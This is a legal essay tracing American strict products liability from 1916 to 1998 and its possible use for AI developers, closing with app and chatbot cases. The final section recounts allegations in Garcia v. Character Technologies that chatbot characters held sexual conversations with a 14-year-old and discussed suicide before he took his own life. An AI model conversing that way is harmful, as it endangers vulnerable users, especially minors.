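# Strict Products Liability as a Model for Holding AI Developers Liable

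## How American courts made manufacturers strictly liable, 1916 to 1965

Products liability is the law of who pays when a defective product injures someone. In the United States, it took its modern shape between 1916 and 1965. Lawyers usually say that before 1916, most people hurt by a badly made product could not sue the manufacturer unless they had bought the product directly from it. By 1965, a manufacturer could owe such people damages even if it had been careful. Lawyers, legislators and campaigners now cite that change as a model for holding developers of artificial intelligence (AI) liable, and some cite it as a warning.

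A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can claim damages. In most accident claims, the injured person must prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay even if it did not intend the harm and took reasonable care. Open Casebook's *Strict Liability and Product Liability*, a teaching text, gives keeping wild animals and using explosives as examples. It also favours strict liability for developers of emerging technology such as autonomous vehicles, at least until the proper safety standards are known.

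Some injured buyers could also sue under contract law. An ordinary sale carries an implied warranty, a promise that the goods are reasonably fit for their usual purpose, whether or not the seller says so. A buyer who sues on that promise need not prove carelessness, so contract law had a form of strict liability long before tort law did. But warranty claims required privity, a direct contract between the injured person and the defendant, and for a long time so did many negligence claims against manufacturers and suppliers.

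### The mail coach and the motor car

The classic statement of the privity rule comes from an English case, *Winterbottom v. Wright*, decided by the Court of Exchequer in 1842. Wright had contracted with the Postmaster-General to supply a mail coach and keep it in repair. Other contractors supplied the horses and hired the drivers. In August 1840 the coach gave way because of hidden defects, threw its driver, Winterbottom, from his seat and lamed him for life. Winterbottom alleged that Wright had neglected the repairs. The court ruled against him without trying that allegation, because Wright had made his promise to the Postmaster-General, not to Winterbottom.

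The judges worried about where liability would stop. Lord Abinger reasoned that if the driver could sue, so could every passenger and any passer-by hurt when the coach overturned, and he feared "an infinity of actions". Baron Alderson thought that if the court went one step beyond the parties to the contract, "there is no reason why we should not go fifty". Abinger also thought it unfair that a stranger could reopen the matter after a contractor had satisfied his customer and settled his accounts. One of the judges admitted that this left the driver without a remedy but said the hardship should not influence the court.

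American judges made exceptions for things that were dangerous in themselves. New York's line of cases began with a seller who put the wrong label on a poison. In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), decided by the New York Court of Appeals, the dangerous thing was a car. Buick had sold it to a dealer, who sold it to Donald MacPherson. While MacPherson was in the car, the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled and the car collapsed, throwing him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another company. There was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the bad wood and that Buick had not done one.

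Buick argued that the exception covered only things whose normal function is to injure or destroy. Judge Benjamin Cardozo disagreed, citing earlier New York decisions that had applied it to a scaffold and a coffee urn. He held that if a thing was reasonably certain to put life and limb in peril when negligently made, and the manufacturer knew that people other than the buyer would use it without testing it again, the manufacturer owed those people a duty of care "irrespective of contract". A car designed to go fifty miles an hour was plainly dangerous if negligently made. Buick also knew that people other than the buyer would use it, because it had seats for three and the buyer was a dealer, who would almost certainly not drive it.

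The decision removed only the privity requirement. MacPherson still had to prove negligence, which he could do because Buick had skipped an inspection that would have revealed the defect. If Buick had tested the wheel properly and missed the flaw, he would have recovered nothing. Chief Judge Willard Bartlett, dissenting, pointed out that the wheel came from a reputable firm that had supplied Buick with 80,000 wheels, none of them known to be defective before this one. Cardozo declined to decide whether the maker of a component, here the wheel company, owed the same duty to the final user.

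### The exploding bottle

The Supreme Court of California's *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944) shows how hard that burden of proof could be to meet. Gladys Escola, a waitress, was moving bottles from a case to a refrigerator when the fourth one broke in her hand and cut it deeply. The bottles had been in the restaurant for at least 36 hours. Another employee threw the pieces away soon afterwards. Escola told the court she could not show any specific act of negligence, and she relied entirely on the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself").

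The doctrine allows a jury to infer negligence from the accident itself on two conditions. The defendant must have had exclusive control of the thing that caused the injury, and the accident must be of a kind that does not ordinarily happen without negligence. The bottler no longer had control when the bottle burst, but the majority held that control at the time of the alleged carelessness was enough if Escola showed that she had handled the bottle carefully and that nothing had damaged it since that time. On the second condition, the majority relied on a chemical engineer from the company that made the glass, who called its tests "pretty near" infallible. The company tested about one bottle in 600 at 450 pounds per square inch, while the normal pressure in a Coca-Cola bottle was below 50. The majority reasoned that a sound, properly filled bottle does not explode and that the bottler could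 have found an unsound one.

The bottler did not repeat those tests on used bottles. The majority said that if retesting was not commercially practicable, the bottler should not have reused the bottles. That is a demanding standard of reasonable care. The bottler had presented evidence that it took considerable precautions, and the majority left the jury to decide whether this evidence dispelled the inference of negligence.

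Justice Roger Traynor agreed that Escola should win but wrote a separate opinion that no other justice joined. He thought the court was imposing liability without negligence while calling it negligence, and that it should admit this. He argued that a manufacturer should bear "absolute liability" when it markets an article knowing that people will use it without inspection, and a defect in the article injures someone.

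### Traynor's reasons

Traynor's arguments deserve to be set out one at a time, since the case for AI liability reuses them.

Justice Roger Traynor's first argument was about prevention. He wrote that the law should place responsibility on whoever can do most to reduce the danger from defective products. In his view that was the manufacturer, which can foresee some dangers and keep others from happening again, while the public can do neither.

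He next argued that when injuries still occur, the loss may be "an overwhelming misfortune" to the person injured, but the manufacturer can insure against the risk and pass the cost on to all its customers in the price.

Another argument for strict liability was that manufacturers know more than injured people about how their products are made. Manufacturing processes are often valuable secrets, and an injured person can hardly identify what went wrong inside a factory or refute the manufacturer's evidence that it took care. A rule that requires such proof therefore favours the manufacturer.

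Traynor added two arguments that people cite less often. First, mass production had ended the close relationship between maker and customer, and advertising and trade marks had taught buyers to accept goods on faith, so the maker's obligations should change too. Second, the law was already reaching much the same result indirectly. A retailer owed its customer a warranty of safety without proof of fault, and could then recover its loss from the wholesaler or manufacturer under the warranty in its own purchase. Letting the injured person sue the manufacturer directly would save a lawsuit. Traynor limited the liability to injuries that arose from normal and proper use and were traceable to the product's condition when it reached the market.

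Suppose a bottler sells 100 million bottles a year, and 100 of them explode, each causing an injury that costs the victim $10,000, for a total of $1 million. A better inspection would cost $2 million a year and prevent half of the injuries, saving $500,000. If reasonable care means taking the precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent, the bottler is not negligent for skipping this inspection, and the victims bear their own losses. Under strict liability, the bottler owes them the whole $1 million, or one cent per bottle sold.

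The bottler still does not buy the inspection, because $2 million is more than it would save in damages. In this example strict liability moves the loss and prevents none of it. The rule affects safety when the figures change. Suppose that an engineer at the company thinks of a way to do the same inspection for $400,000. A strictly liable bottler gains $100,000 a year by adopting it, whether or not any victim's lawyer ever hears of it. Under negligence the company risks paying only if a plaintiff can discover that the cheaper inspection was possible and convince a jury, which is where Traynor's point about secret processes bites. (The sums leave out lawyers' fees and the running costs of insurance, so the true figure would be more than a cent.)

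### From warranty to tort

No other judge joined Traynor in 1944, and for some years courts moved toward strict liability through contract law instead. They had already let consumers of bad food sue manufacturers for breach of warranty without privity, and by the 1950s some courts allowed the same for hair treatments, soap powder and grinding wheels. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors, Inc.* (1960), the Supreme Court of New Jersey extended the rule to cars. Claus Henningsen had bought a new Plymouth as a gift for his wife, Helen. Ten days after delivery, when the car had been driven 468 miles, she heard something crack, the steering wheel spun in her hands and the car hit a brick wall. The crash destroyed the evidence of what had failed, and the trial judge dismissed the negligence claim.

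That left the warranty claim, which faced two obstacles. Helen Henningsen had signed no contract, and the form her husband signed replaced every warranty with a promise to exchange defective parts for 90 days or 4,000 miles, if the owner sent them to the factory at his own expense. The court found the print hard to read. The form was also the standard one of the manufacturers' trade association, so shopping elsewhere would have helped little. The court held that an implied warranty accompanies a new car to its ultimate purchaser, and saw no reason to distinguish "a fly in a bottle of beverage and a defective automobile". It also struck down the disclaimer as contrary to public policy. Odgers's *Sales* reports that the court extended the warranty to the buyer's family and to anyone using the car with his consent.

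In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963), Traynor concluded for a unanimous Supreme Court of California that a warranty is one in little more than name if it requires no contract and the parties cannot sign it away. William Greenman's wife had given him a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe, for Christmas in 1955. Two years later he was turning a piece of wood on it when the wood flew out and struck him on the forehead. His experts testified that the screws holding the machine together were inadequate, so normal vibration worked it loose. The jury awarded him $65,000 against the manufacturer.

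The manufacturer's main defence was that Greenman had given notice too late. Sales law required a buyer to give notice of a breach of warranty within a reasonable time, and he had waited about ten and a half months. Traynor answered that the rule made sense between merchants but was a trap for an injured consumer, who would not think of writing to a company with which he had never dealt. That was enough to reject the defence, but the court also held that Greenman did not need a warranty at all. A manufacturer is strictly liable in tort when it markets an article knowing that people will use it without inspecting it for defects, and a defect in it injures someone. The purpose was to make manufacturers bear the cost of such injuries instead of people "powerless to protect themselves". Contract rules would apply only where they served that purpose. For the reasons behind the rule, Traynor referred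 readers to earlier cases and scholarship, including his own opinion in *Escola*.

### Section 402A

The rule spread through Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which courts were not required to follow. Restatements are summaries of American law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The Institute approved the new section in 1964, and it appeared in 1965. William Prosser, a torts scholar, was in charge of the drafting. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reprints the text.

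Subsection (1) makes anyone who sells a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" liable for physical harm it causes to the ultimate user or consumer, or to that person's property. This covers retailers as well as manufacturers. The text does not mention bystanders, and it does not cover purely financial loss.

Under (1)(a), the rule applies only to sellers in the business of selling such products, so it does not cover a householder who sells an old lawnmower. Under (1)(b), the seller must expect the product to reach the user without substantial change, and the product must in fact do so. The seller is therefore not liable for what someone else later does to the product.

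Subsection (2) removes the two old defences, lack of negligence and lack of privity. The seller is liable even if it "has exercised all possible care" (clause (a)), and even if the user did not buy the product from it and has no contract with it (clause (b)).

The phrase "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" is hard to interpret. Almost anything can hurt someone, and the drafters did not want to make sellers insure against every injury. They explained in their official comments, which Open Textbooks for Hong Kong quotes, that the product must be more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, given what people commonly know about it. Good whiskey is not defective just because it makes people drunk, but whiskey containing a dangerous amount of fuel oil is. The example works because the bad batch can be compared with proper whiskey. It helps much less when every unit is the same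 and the complaint is about the design or a missing warning, and later courts struggled with both kinds of complaint.

The section was well ahead of the law, although Prosser presented it as a summary of where the law was going. Drafts from 1961 and 1962 had covered only food and products for intimate bodily use. To support extending the rule to "any product", Prosser cited forty cases, which George Priest, a historian of the doctrine, checked two decades later. According to *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability* (Pushaw 2025), Priest found that three clearly adopted strict products liability and five more possibly did. In the other thirty-two, the courts had only relaxed the privity requirement, and the plaintiffs had recovered for breach of warranty or negligence.

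### What the drafters meant, and how new it was

The intended scope of Section 402A matters when it is cited as a precedent for a new kind of product. Priest argued in 1989 that its drafters wanted automatic recovery only for manufacturing defects, where one unit differs from its intended design, and meant to leave design and warnings to negligence. His best evidence is in the section's comments, where 51 of the 54 examples of cases it would govern involve manufacturing defects, mostly in food or products for bodily use. Priest also noted that corporate defence lawyers raised no serious objection to the section, which would be odd if they had thought it applied strict liability to every product's design.

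Michael Green, a torts scholar, re-examined that evidence in *The Unappreciated Congruity of the Second and Third Torts Restatements* (2009). He argues that the drafters took strict liability from warranty law, where the test is how a product performs, and were not sorting defects into types. Under that test, a gun that goes off in its owner's hand without anyone touching the trigger is defective, regardless of whether the designer or the factory was to blame. He attributes the 51 examples to the cases that existed before 1964, not to a decision to leave out other types of defect. The scholars Gregory Keating and Kenneth Abraham also reject Priest's narrow reading.

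Pushaw sides with Priest and finds no sign that Prosser extended strict liability to designs and warnings before the 1971 edition of his treatise. Yet he concedes that nobody can settle the question and that the drafters probably gave little thought to types of defect, which brings him quite close to Green. The leading cases also fit the performance account better. Nobody learned which part of Helen Henningsen's car had failed, or why. Pushaw and Priest count the defect in Greenman's lathe as a manufacturing defect. But Greenman's experts criticized the design when they said there were better ways to fasten the machine together, and Traynor's opinion refers to "a defect in design and manufacture".

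Green agrees with the other side that nobody in 1964 expected courts to use Section 402A to decide how much safety a manufacturer should build into a product that works as intended. A manufacturer can always make a car safer, for example by building it more like a tank. Courts later took on such questions, but the drafters had given them no method for answering them.

Historians also disagree about why the change came when it did. In a 1985 article Priest credited a generation of law professors, above all Fleming James, Friedrich Kessler and Prosser, who had persuaded their colleagues by the late 1950s that businesses should bear the cost of the injuries their products cause. Others point to the growth of consumer politics since the New Deal, or to trial lawyers. Paul Rubin and Martin Bailey, whose work Pushaw summarises, stress that the trial lawyers' association set up an exchange in the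 1960s for members to share information on product cases, expert witnesses and tactics. These explanations are compatible, because the trial lawyers had a financial reason to use the professors' argument.

If the legal historian Alexandra Lahav is right, the break of 1916 was much smaller than textbooks suggest. One standard torts textbook, quoted in *One Step Forward Two Steps Back* (2026), credits Cardozo with having "substantially abolished the privity rule for negligence cases" that year. But according to Pushaw, Lahav's *A Revisionist History of Products Liability* (2023) contends that American courts between 1850 and 1916 routinely held makers and sellers liable for negligence and disregarded the privity defence. On her account, liability grew mostly because mass production put more goods into more hands, while the basic duty stayed the same. Cardozo's opinion gives her some support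 because he presented his ruling as an application of settled New York law, although Bartlett protested that it went further than any earlier case in the court. Her argument is about negligence, however, so it doesn't reduce the importance of courts' later decision to stop requiring proof of carelessness. By Pushaw's count, 41 states adopted Section 402A within ten years.

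## How strict liability was narrowed, what it cost, and why software escaped it

Lawyers now sort product defects into three kinds, as Section 402A did not, and an electric kettle can illustrate them all.

A kettle has a manufacturing defect if the factory fits that one unit with a cracked rivet, so the handle comes off while the owner is pouring. It has a design defect if every kettle in the product line lacks a lid catch, so boiling water floods out whenever one tips over. It has a warning defect if the maker fails to tell users about a danger that is not obvious, such as a base that stays hot enough to burn for ten minutes after the kettle switches off.

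Strict liability works well for manufacturing defects, such as a cracked rivet in a kettle. A court can compare the broken kettle with the maker's drawings, or with another kettle of the same model, without asking how the rivet passed inspection. A design defect, such as the lack of a safety catch, is harder to judge because the kettle matches its drawings. The court must decide how safe a kettle should be, which means asking whether the maker should have added a catch. That is very close to asking whether the maker took reasonable care. The stakes are also higher, because a ruling against a design puts every unit sold in doubt.

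### From consumer expectations to risk and utility

The drafters of Section 402A measured danger against what an ordinary consumer would expect, a standard known as the consumer expectations test. Ausness (2018), in *Sailing Under False Colors*, explains why the test worked badly for designs. Consumers have no realistic expectations about the design of an aeroplane or an industrial machine. The test also protected manufacturers whose products were obviously dangerous, even if a better design would have removed the danger. For example, anyone can see that the kettle's lid has no catch, so a buyer could hardly claim to be surprised when it spilled.

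The Supreme Court of California kept the test and added a second one in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978). In 1970 Ray Barker was filling in for the regular driver of a high-lift loader on a building site. He was raising lumber from steeply sloping ground when the load seemed to tip. Other workers shouted at him to jump, and a piece of lumber struck him as he scrambled away. His experts said the loader needed a roll bar, seat belts and outriggers (arms that steady a machine against the ground). The defence experts replied that a seat belt would have made it harder to escape in an emergency and that the loader was not meant for such steep ground. The trial judge told the jury that a design was defective only if it was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use", and the jury found for the defendants by ten votes to two.

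The court reversed the judgment and held that a plaintiff could prove a design defect in either of two ways. The first was to show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a reasonably foreseeable way. The second was what lawyers now call the risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Jurors could consider how grave and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and drawbacks would be.

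The state's trial lawyers' association argued that any such weighing "rings of negligence". The judges answered that some weighing was unavoidable. Moving a car's fuel tank, for example, might prevent one explosion but cause more injuries in more common kinds of crash. But they kept two differences from negligence. Once the plaintiff showed that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer had to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. And a manufacturer that had taken every reasonable precaution would still be liable if the jury concluded, with hindsight, that the design was unsafe.

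Shifting the burden of proof could matter a great deal. In *Pietrone v. American Honda Motor Co* (1987), another California case, the trial judge decided that the plaintiff had done enough to put the design before the jury without further evidence on alternative designs, and Honda offered no defence.

Most courts that adopted the risk-utility test gave plaintiffs less help. According to Ausness, the test came to resemble the negligence formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947 in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* Under that formula, a defendant who skips a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the gravity of the harm (L). Suppose a lid catch would cost 50 cents per kettle. Without it, one kettle in 100,000 scalds someone, and the average injury costs $80,000, so P × L is 80 cents. Leaving out the catch is therefore negligent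 under Hand's formula, and the design is defective under the risk-utility test.

If the catch costs $1.20 instead, the maker is not negligent and the design is not defective. People scalded by the kettle recover nothing, although the maker could have covered all their losses by adding 80 cents to the price. Traynor's argument that manufacturers should spread losses among their customers would favour compensating them at either price, but that argument no longer decides the case under the risk-utility test.

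California also partly retreated. In *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994), its Supreme Court required the risk-utility test whenever jurors need expert testimony to decide whether a product is defective, according to *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2010). The consumer expectations test therefore no longer applies to most complicated machinery.

The law on warnings changed faster. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court of New Jersey allowed people to recover for a missing warning even if nobody could have known of the danger when the product was sold. After heavy criticism, the court largely abandoned that position two years later. Most states now require a seller to warn only of risks that it knew about or that science could have revealed at the time of sale. Ausness regards this as effectively a negligence standard.

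### The Restatement of 1998

The American Law Institute approved a new Restatement in 1997 and published it in 1998, replacing Section 402A. Section 2 defines the three kinds of defect separately. Liability for manufacturing defects remains strict. A design is defective only if "a reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The same test applies to warnings, with reasonable instructions or warnings in place of the alternative design.

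FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* explains that the plaintiff must prove that the alternative design is practical and does not merely trade one danger for another. The plaintiff need not build a prototype; an expert can testify that the manufacturer could reasonably have adopted the design at the time of sale. The official comments allow a possible exception for a product so dangerous and so nearly useless that no reasonable person who understood the risks would use it. Consumer expectations are now one factor among several in judging a design.

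Plaintiffs' lawyers complained that having to show a reasonable alternative design made cases too expensive to bring, while defence lawyers disliked the prospect of losing a case because of a design that nobody had built or tested. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, reports that few courts have adopted the Institute's requirement, but that a majority use some form of risk-utility test for designs and a reasonableness test for warnings.

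Design and warning claims make up most products litigation, so most of what lawyers call strict products liability is now close to negligence. Ausness would stop calling it strict liability in those cases and judge manufacturers openly on their conduct. Some differences from negligence remain. In California, a manufacturer defending its design under the risk-utility test still carries the burden of proof, and almost everywhere manufacturers are strictly liable for manufacturing defects, such as a cracked rivet.

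### Insurance, vaccines and innovation

Part of the pressure to narrow the law came from an insurance crisis. In 1985 and 1986, many American businesses and local governments found liability insurance very expensive or could not buy it at all. Premiums for general liability cover roughly tripled between 1984 and 1986. George Priest, the historian of Section 402A, blamed the crisis on the growth of tort liability in *The Current Insurance Crisis and Modern Tort Law* (1987).

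Priest argued that courts had turned manufacturers into insurers of their customers, and that this had made the manufacturers' own insurance pools unstable. If three firms have expected claims of $20,000, $60,000 and $100,000 a year, an insurer that cannot tell them apart must charge each at least the average, $60,000. The safest firm may decide to bear its own losses instead. When it leaves, the average for the other two rises to $80,000, which gives the middle firm a reason to leave as well. Priest thought that broader liability widened the differences between safe and risky firms and so drove the safer ones out of the pool.

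The rise in premiums is documented, but Priest inferred its cause. Falling interest rates could also explain it. Insurers invest premiums until claims fall due, so when they earn less on those investments, they must charge more. Liability had been growing for two decades, whereas premiums jumped within about two years. Priest's mechanism could produce a sudden collapse, but so could a change in the financial markets, and both may have contributed.

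The link between lawsuits and the loss of a product is clearer for childhood vaccines. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) cites figures from Richard Manning on the combined vaccine against diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus. Its manufacturers faced an average of two suits a year from 1978 to 1980 and 217 a year from 1985 to 1987, though the vaccine stayed essentially the same. According to the US Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), two of the three American manufacturers withdrew, and the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales.

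Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. A tax on each dose pays for a compensation fund, and injured people must apply to the fund before they can sue a manufacturer. The fund can compensate them without proof that anyone was careless or that the vaccine was defective. Goldberg and Zipursky point out that Congress acted partly because biology and regulation left manufacturers little room to make a safer vaccine. Liability could therefore raise the price of vaccines, or drive them off the market, without making them much safer.

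W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), compared liability costs with research spending among American manufacturers. Research spending rose with liability costs up to moderate levels, but fell when those costs were very high. At the average level in their sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15 percent. The likely reason is that companies pay for research into safer products until liability costs make it cheaper to drop the product. However, this explanation is an interpretation of a statistical pattern, and industries with high liability costs differ from others in many ways.

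Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied something closer to an experiment in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). Around 1990, jaw implants containing Teflon failed in large numbers. Their manufacturer went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the material. DuPont and other large suppliers then restricted sales to makers of permanent implants. Galasso and Luo compared patenting before and after these events and found that patents on implants fell by roughly a third relative to patents on other medical devices. Patenting by the suppliers did not change significantly. In 1998 Congress passed a law to protect suppliers of such materials.

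The comparison is good evidence that liability caused the fall, but the study measured only patents, so it doesn't show how patients' health was affected. Some of the lost inventions might have been harmful, and others might have been safer than the implants already in use. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* raises the concern about losing safer products. A new product can be safer overall than an old one and still carry an unfamiliar risk. If courts treat unfamiliar risks more harshly, they discourage the safer product.

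### The dispute over safety

Traynor's first argument for strict liability was that it would prevent injuries. Polinsky and Shavell doubt that it prevents many when a product is widely sold. Customers already avoid products with a reputation for injuring people, and regulators already set safety standards, so liability should be credited only with any safety it adds beyond these.

They rely on a handful of studies. Priest examined accident rates in the 1970s and 1980s, when product suits multiplied, and found no discernible effect. His figures included many accidents that had nothing to do with defective products, so a small improvement could easily have gone unnoticed. In two studies of small aircraft, Andrew Craig and Robert Martin found no sign that lawsuits had made flying safer. The industry's spending on claims and legal defence rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986,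 yet the fatal accident rate fell more slowly after 1970 than it had in the previous twenty years. This slowdown does not prove that liability was useless, because the easiest improvements may have come first.

The research on cars is more informative. John Graham found no detectable effect of liability on road deaths between 1950 and 1988, but he also studied five specific dangers, including the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto. He concluded that liability was not necessary for any of the improvements, since other pressures would eventually have produced them, though it seemed to have brought some of them about sooner. Liability could therefore still have mattered, because people can die during a few years' delay in fixing a fuel tank.

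Goldberg and Zipursky object that Polinsky and Shavell demand statistical proof from tort law while accepting anecdotes about the power of markets and regulators. They add that aircraft and vaccines are poor guides to toasters and power tools, because an aircraft manufacturer already has to make safe planes to sell any. They cite a 1983 study by George Eads and Peter Reuter, who interviewed executives at large firms and found that liability influenced design more than regulation or reputation did. The same executives often could not tell what the law required them to change. Liability, regulation and reputation also depend on one another, because a lawsuit can uncover a danger that newspapers and regulators then learn about.

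Polinsky and Shavell's argument about costs is stronger. For every dollar injured people receive through product claims, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. Many victims also have health or disability insurance that would have covered some of their losses anyway. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that liability to customers is often not worth its cost for widely sold products, though they do not call for immediate reform. They think the case for liability is stronger for products that sell in small numbers, and for injuries to strangers, who cannot punish a company by buying elsewhere.

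Goldberg and Zipursky concede that the system is expensive and sometimes unpredictable. Their deeper objection is that anyone a company wrongfully injures should be able to hold it to account, whatever the effect on accident rates. On Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, a woman whose toaster caught fire would have no claim even if she could prove that the manufacturer had recklessly ignored the danger. As the example shows, their argument applies to all liability to customers, including liability for proven carelessness. They do not compare strict liability with liability for carelessness, so the dispute reveals little about strict liability in particular.

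### Why software stayed outside

Software companies avoided most of this law even though no statute gave them a general exemption, partly because courts applied strict liability to products and not to services. Sharkey traces the distinction to judges' reluctance to hold doctors, architects and other professionals liable when they had worked carefully. A service depends on human judgment, whereas a product is "a physical article which results from a manufacturing process", according to a California court that she quotes. A program written for a single client resembles an engineer's service, and even a program sold in millions of identical copies is not obviously a physical article.

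The kind of harm software caused also helped it escape strict liability. When accounting software fails, the customer usually loses money or data, and nobody is physically injured. The 1998 Restatement leaves purely financial loss, and damage to the defective product itself, to contract law. A company that lost a week of sales because of a faulty program would therefore have no products liability claim, even if a court agreed that the program was a product.

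That left customers relying on their contracts, which software companies had written to protect themselves. Software licences typically offer the program "as is" and disclaim all liability. Courts had stopped manufacturers from using disclaimers to avoid paying for injuries, as the New Jersey court did in *Henningsen*, and the 1998 Restatement confirms that disclaimers do not defeat a valid products claim. But these rules do little for a customer whose only claim is in contract. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, adds that negligence claims were also difficult, because lawyers struggled to say what standard of care a programmer should meet.

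The best-known ruling on intangible products is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), decided by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Two people had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, which had bought finished copies from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited the text.

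The court separated the physical book, which may be a product, from the ideas in it, which are not. It feared that people would stop sharing ideas if they could be liable for errors they had taken care to avoid. The plaintiffs suggested limiting strict liability to books that give instructions for dangerous activities, but the court saw no workable line between a book on how to exercise and a book on how to live. It also rejected the negligence claim, because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of what it publishes.

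The plaintiffs' best argument was that several courts had already treated aeronautical charts as products, including one that omitted the highest land near a landing site. A chart, like the mushroom guide, is printed information that people use while doing something dangerous. The court answered that a chart is a technical tool, comparable to a compass, while the guide was more like a book on how to use a compass. A compass that leads its owner over a cliff is a defective product, even if the compass itself does not physically injure the owner.

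The judges then remarked that computer software "that fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might belong with the compass and the chart. The remark was not necessary to the decision and did not bind later courts, but it suggests that intangibility alone would not have kept software outside products liability. However, the remark concerned software that fails at its task. The court did not consider a program that writes advice, which could be compared to the chart or to the mushroom guide.

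## Chatbots and software as products in American courts and EU law, 2023 to 2026

When people began suing over phone apps, American judges had to take up the question left open in the mushroom case. By 2023, young users and their parents had brought large groups of cases against the owners of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that the companies had designed these platforms to addict children. One group was in the California state courts and another in federal court. The two judges had to decide whether a platform is a product, and they gave different answers about a month apart.

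### The split over apps

The state judge ruled first, holding in October 2023 that the platforms were not products. The judge reasoned that strict liability had developed for buyers who never dealt with the manufacturer, and for dangers the manufacturer might not have noticed. Social media users deal with the company directly, and these plaintiffs alleged that the companies had built the addictive features on purpose. The judge also doubted that a court could weigh a platform's risks against its benefits without agreement on what the platform is for. In addition, users don't all get the same platform, because its algorithms adjust it to each of them.

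The judge let the plaintiffs sue for negligence instead. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Plaintiffs can therefore win a case about software design without showing that the software is a product.

The federal ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order granting and denying in part* (2023), came in November. Both sides had asked for an all-or-nothing answer, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers considered each alleged defect separately, asking whether it resembled a feature of physical goods or amounted to ideas and expression. She was unpersuaded by the plaintiffs' points that the companies employ "product managers" and that the apps are tangible because they make phones vibrate. She also did not accept that a platform is simply a service.

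Claims about missing age checks and parental controls passed this test. These features resemble child-proof caps on medicine bottles and parental locks on televisions, and a claim that an app lacks them does not depend on what anyone posts there. Many other claims had already failed. The judge had held that Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that protects online services from liability as publishers of what other people post, barred the claims about recommendation algorithms. All the product claims under Ohio law failed because Ohio's statute covers only tangible things.

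A court that examines each feature can follow the mushroom case and still hold a company liable for a badly designed app. But a lawyer can describe almost any complaint about a company as a missing feature, and the Missouri Court of Appeals judges in *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025) disagreed over this. Rochelle Ameer's son drove for Lyft, a ride-hailing company. In September 2020, according to her claim, teenagers ordered a ride with a false name and email address and an anonymous form of payment, then shot him dead while trying to steal his car. She alleged that the app was defective because it did not verify passengers, although Lyft required identification from anonymous payers in some other states.

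The majority set two conditions for a claim of this kind. The app must be sufficiently similar to a tangible product, and the death must result from a defect in the app itself rather than from the company's services or business model. Lyft had designed the app and distributed it to the public for profit, which satisfied the first condition, and the majority thought the missing passenger checks satisfied the second. Judge John Torbitzky accepted the test but dissented on the result. He thought that a defect had to be something the app did badly and that this app was never meant to verify passengers.

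His objection goes too far if it applies to every omission, because the California court in *Barker* treated a loader's missing roll bar as an ordinary question of design. Still, deciding which customers to accept looks more like running a taxi firm than building a machine. The majority counted three earlier rulings on each side about ride-hailing apps. Two of them contradicted each other, though they came from the same Florida trial court a month apart in 2022.

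### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The first prominent ruling on a chatbot came from a Florida court in May 2025 and concerned Character.AI, an app on which users chat with invented characters. A large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce new text, generates the characters' replies. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded the company behind the app, Character Technologies, after leaving Google in 2021.

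Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using the app in April 2023, when he was 14. The following is her account, which the court had to assume was true. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. He left his basketball team and spent more and more time alone. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, sent the character a last message and took his own life.

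Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google for strict products liability, negligence, deceptive trade practices and wrongful death, among other claims. The defendants moved to dismiss, but Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025).

Florida follows Section 402A, which does not define a product, so Conway looked at how other courts had handled apps and games. Those courts had generally refused to treat words, images and ideas as products, but some had allowed claims about the design of the app that delivered them. Garcia objected to what the characters had said about sex and suicide. She also objected to the app's design, alleging that it did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and was programmed to imitate human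 habits such as stuttering and saying "Uhm". Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

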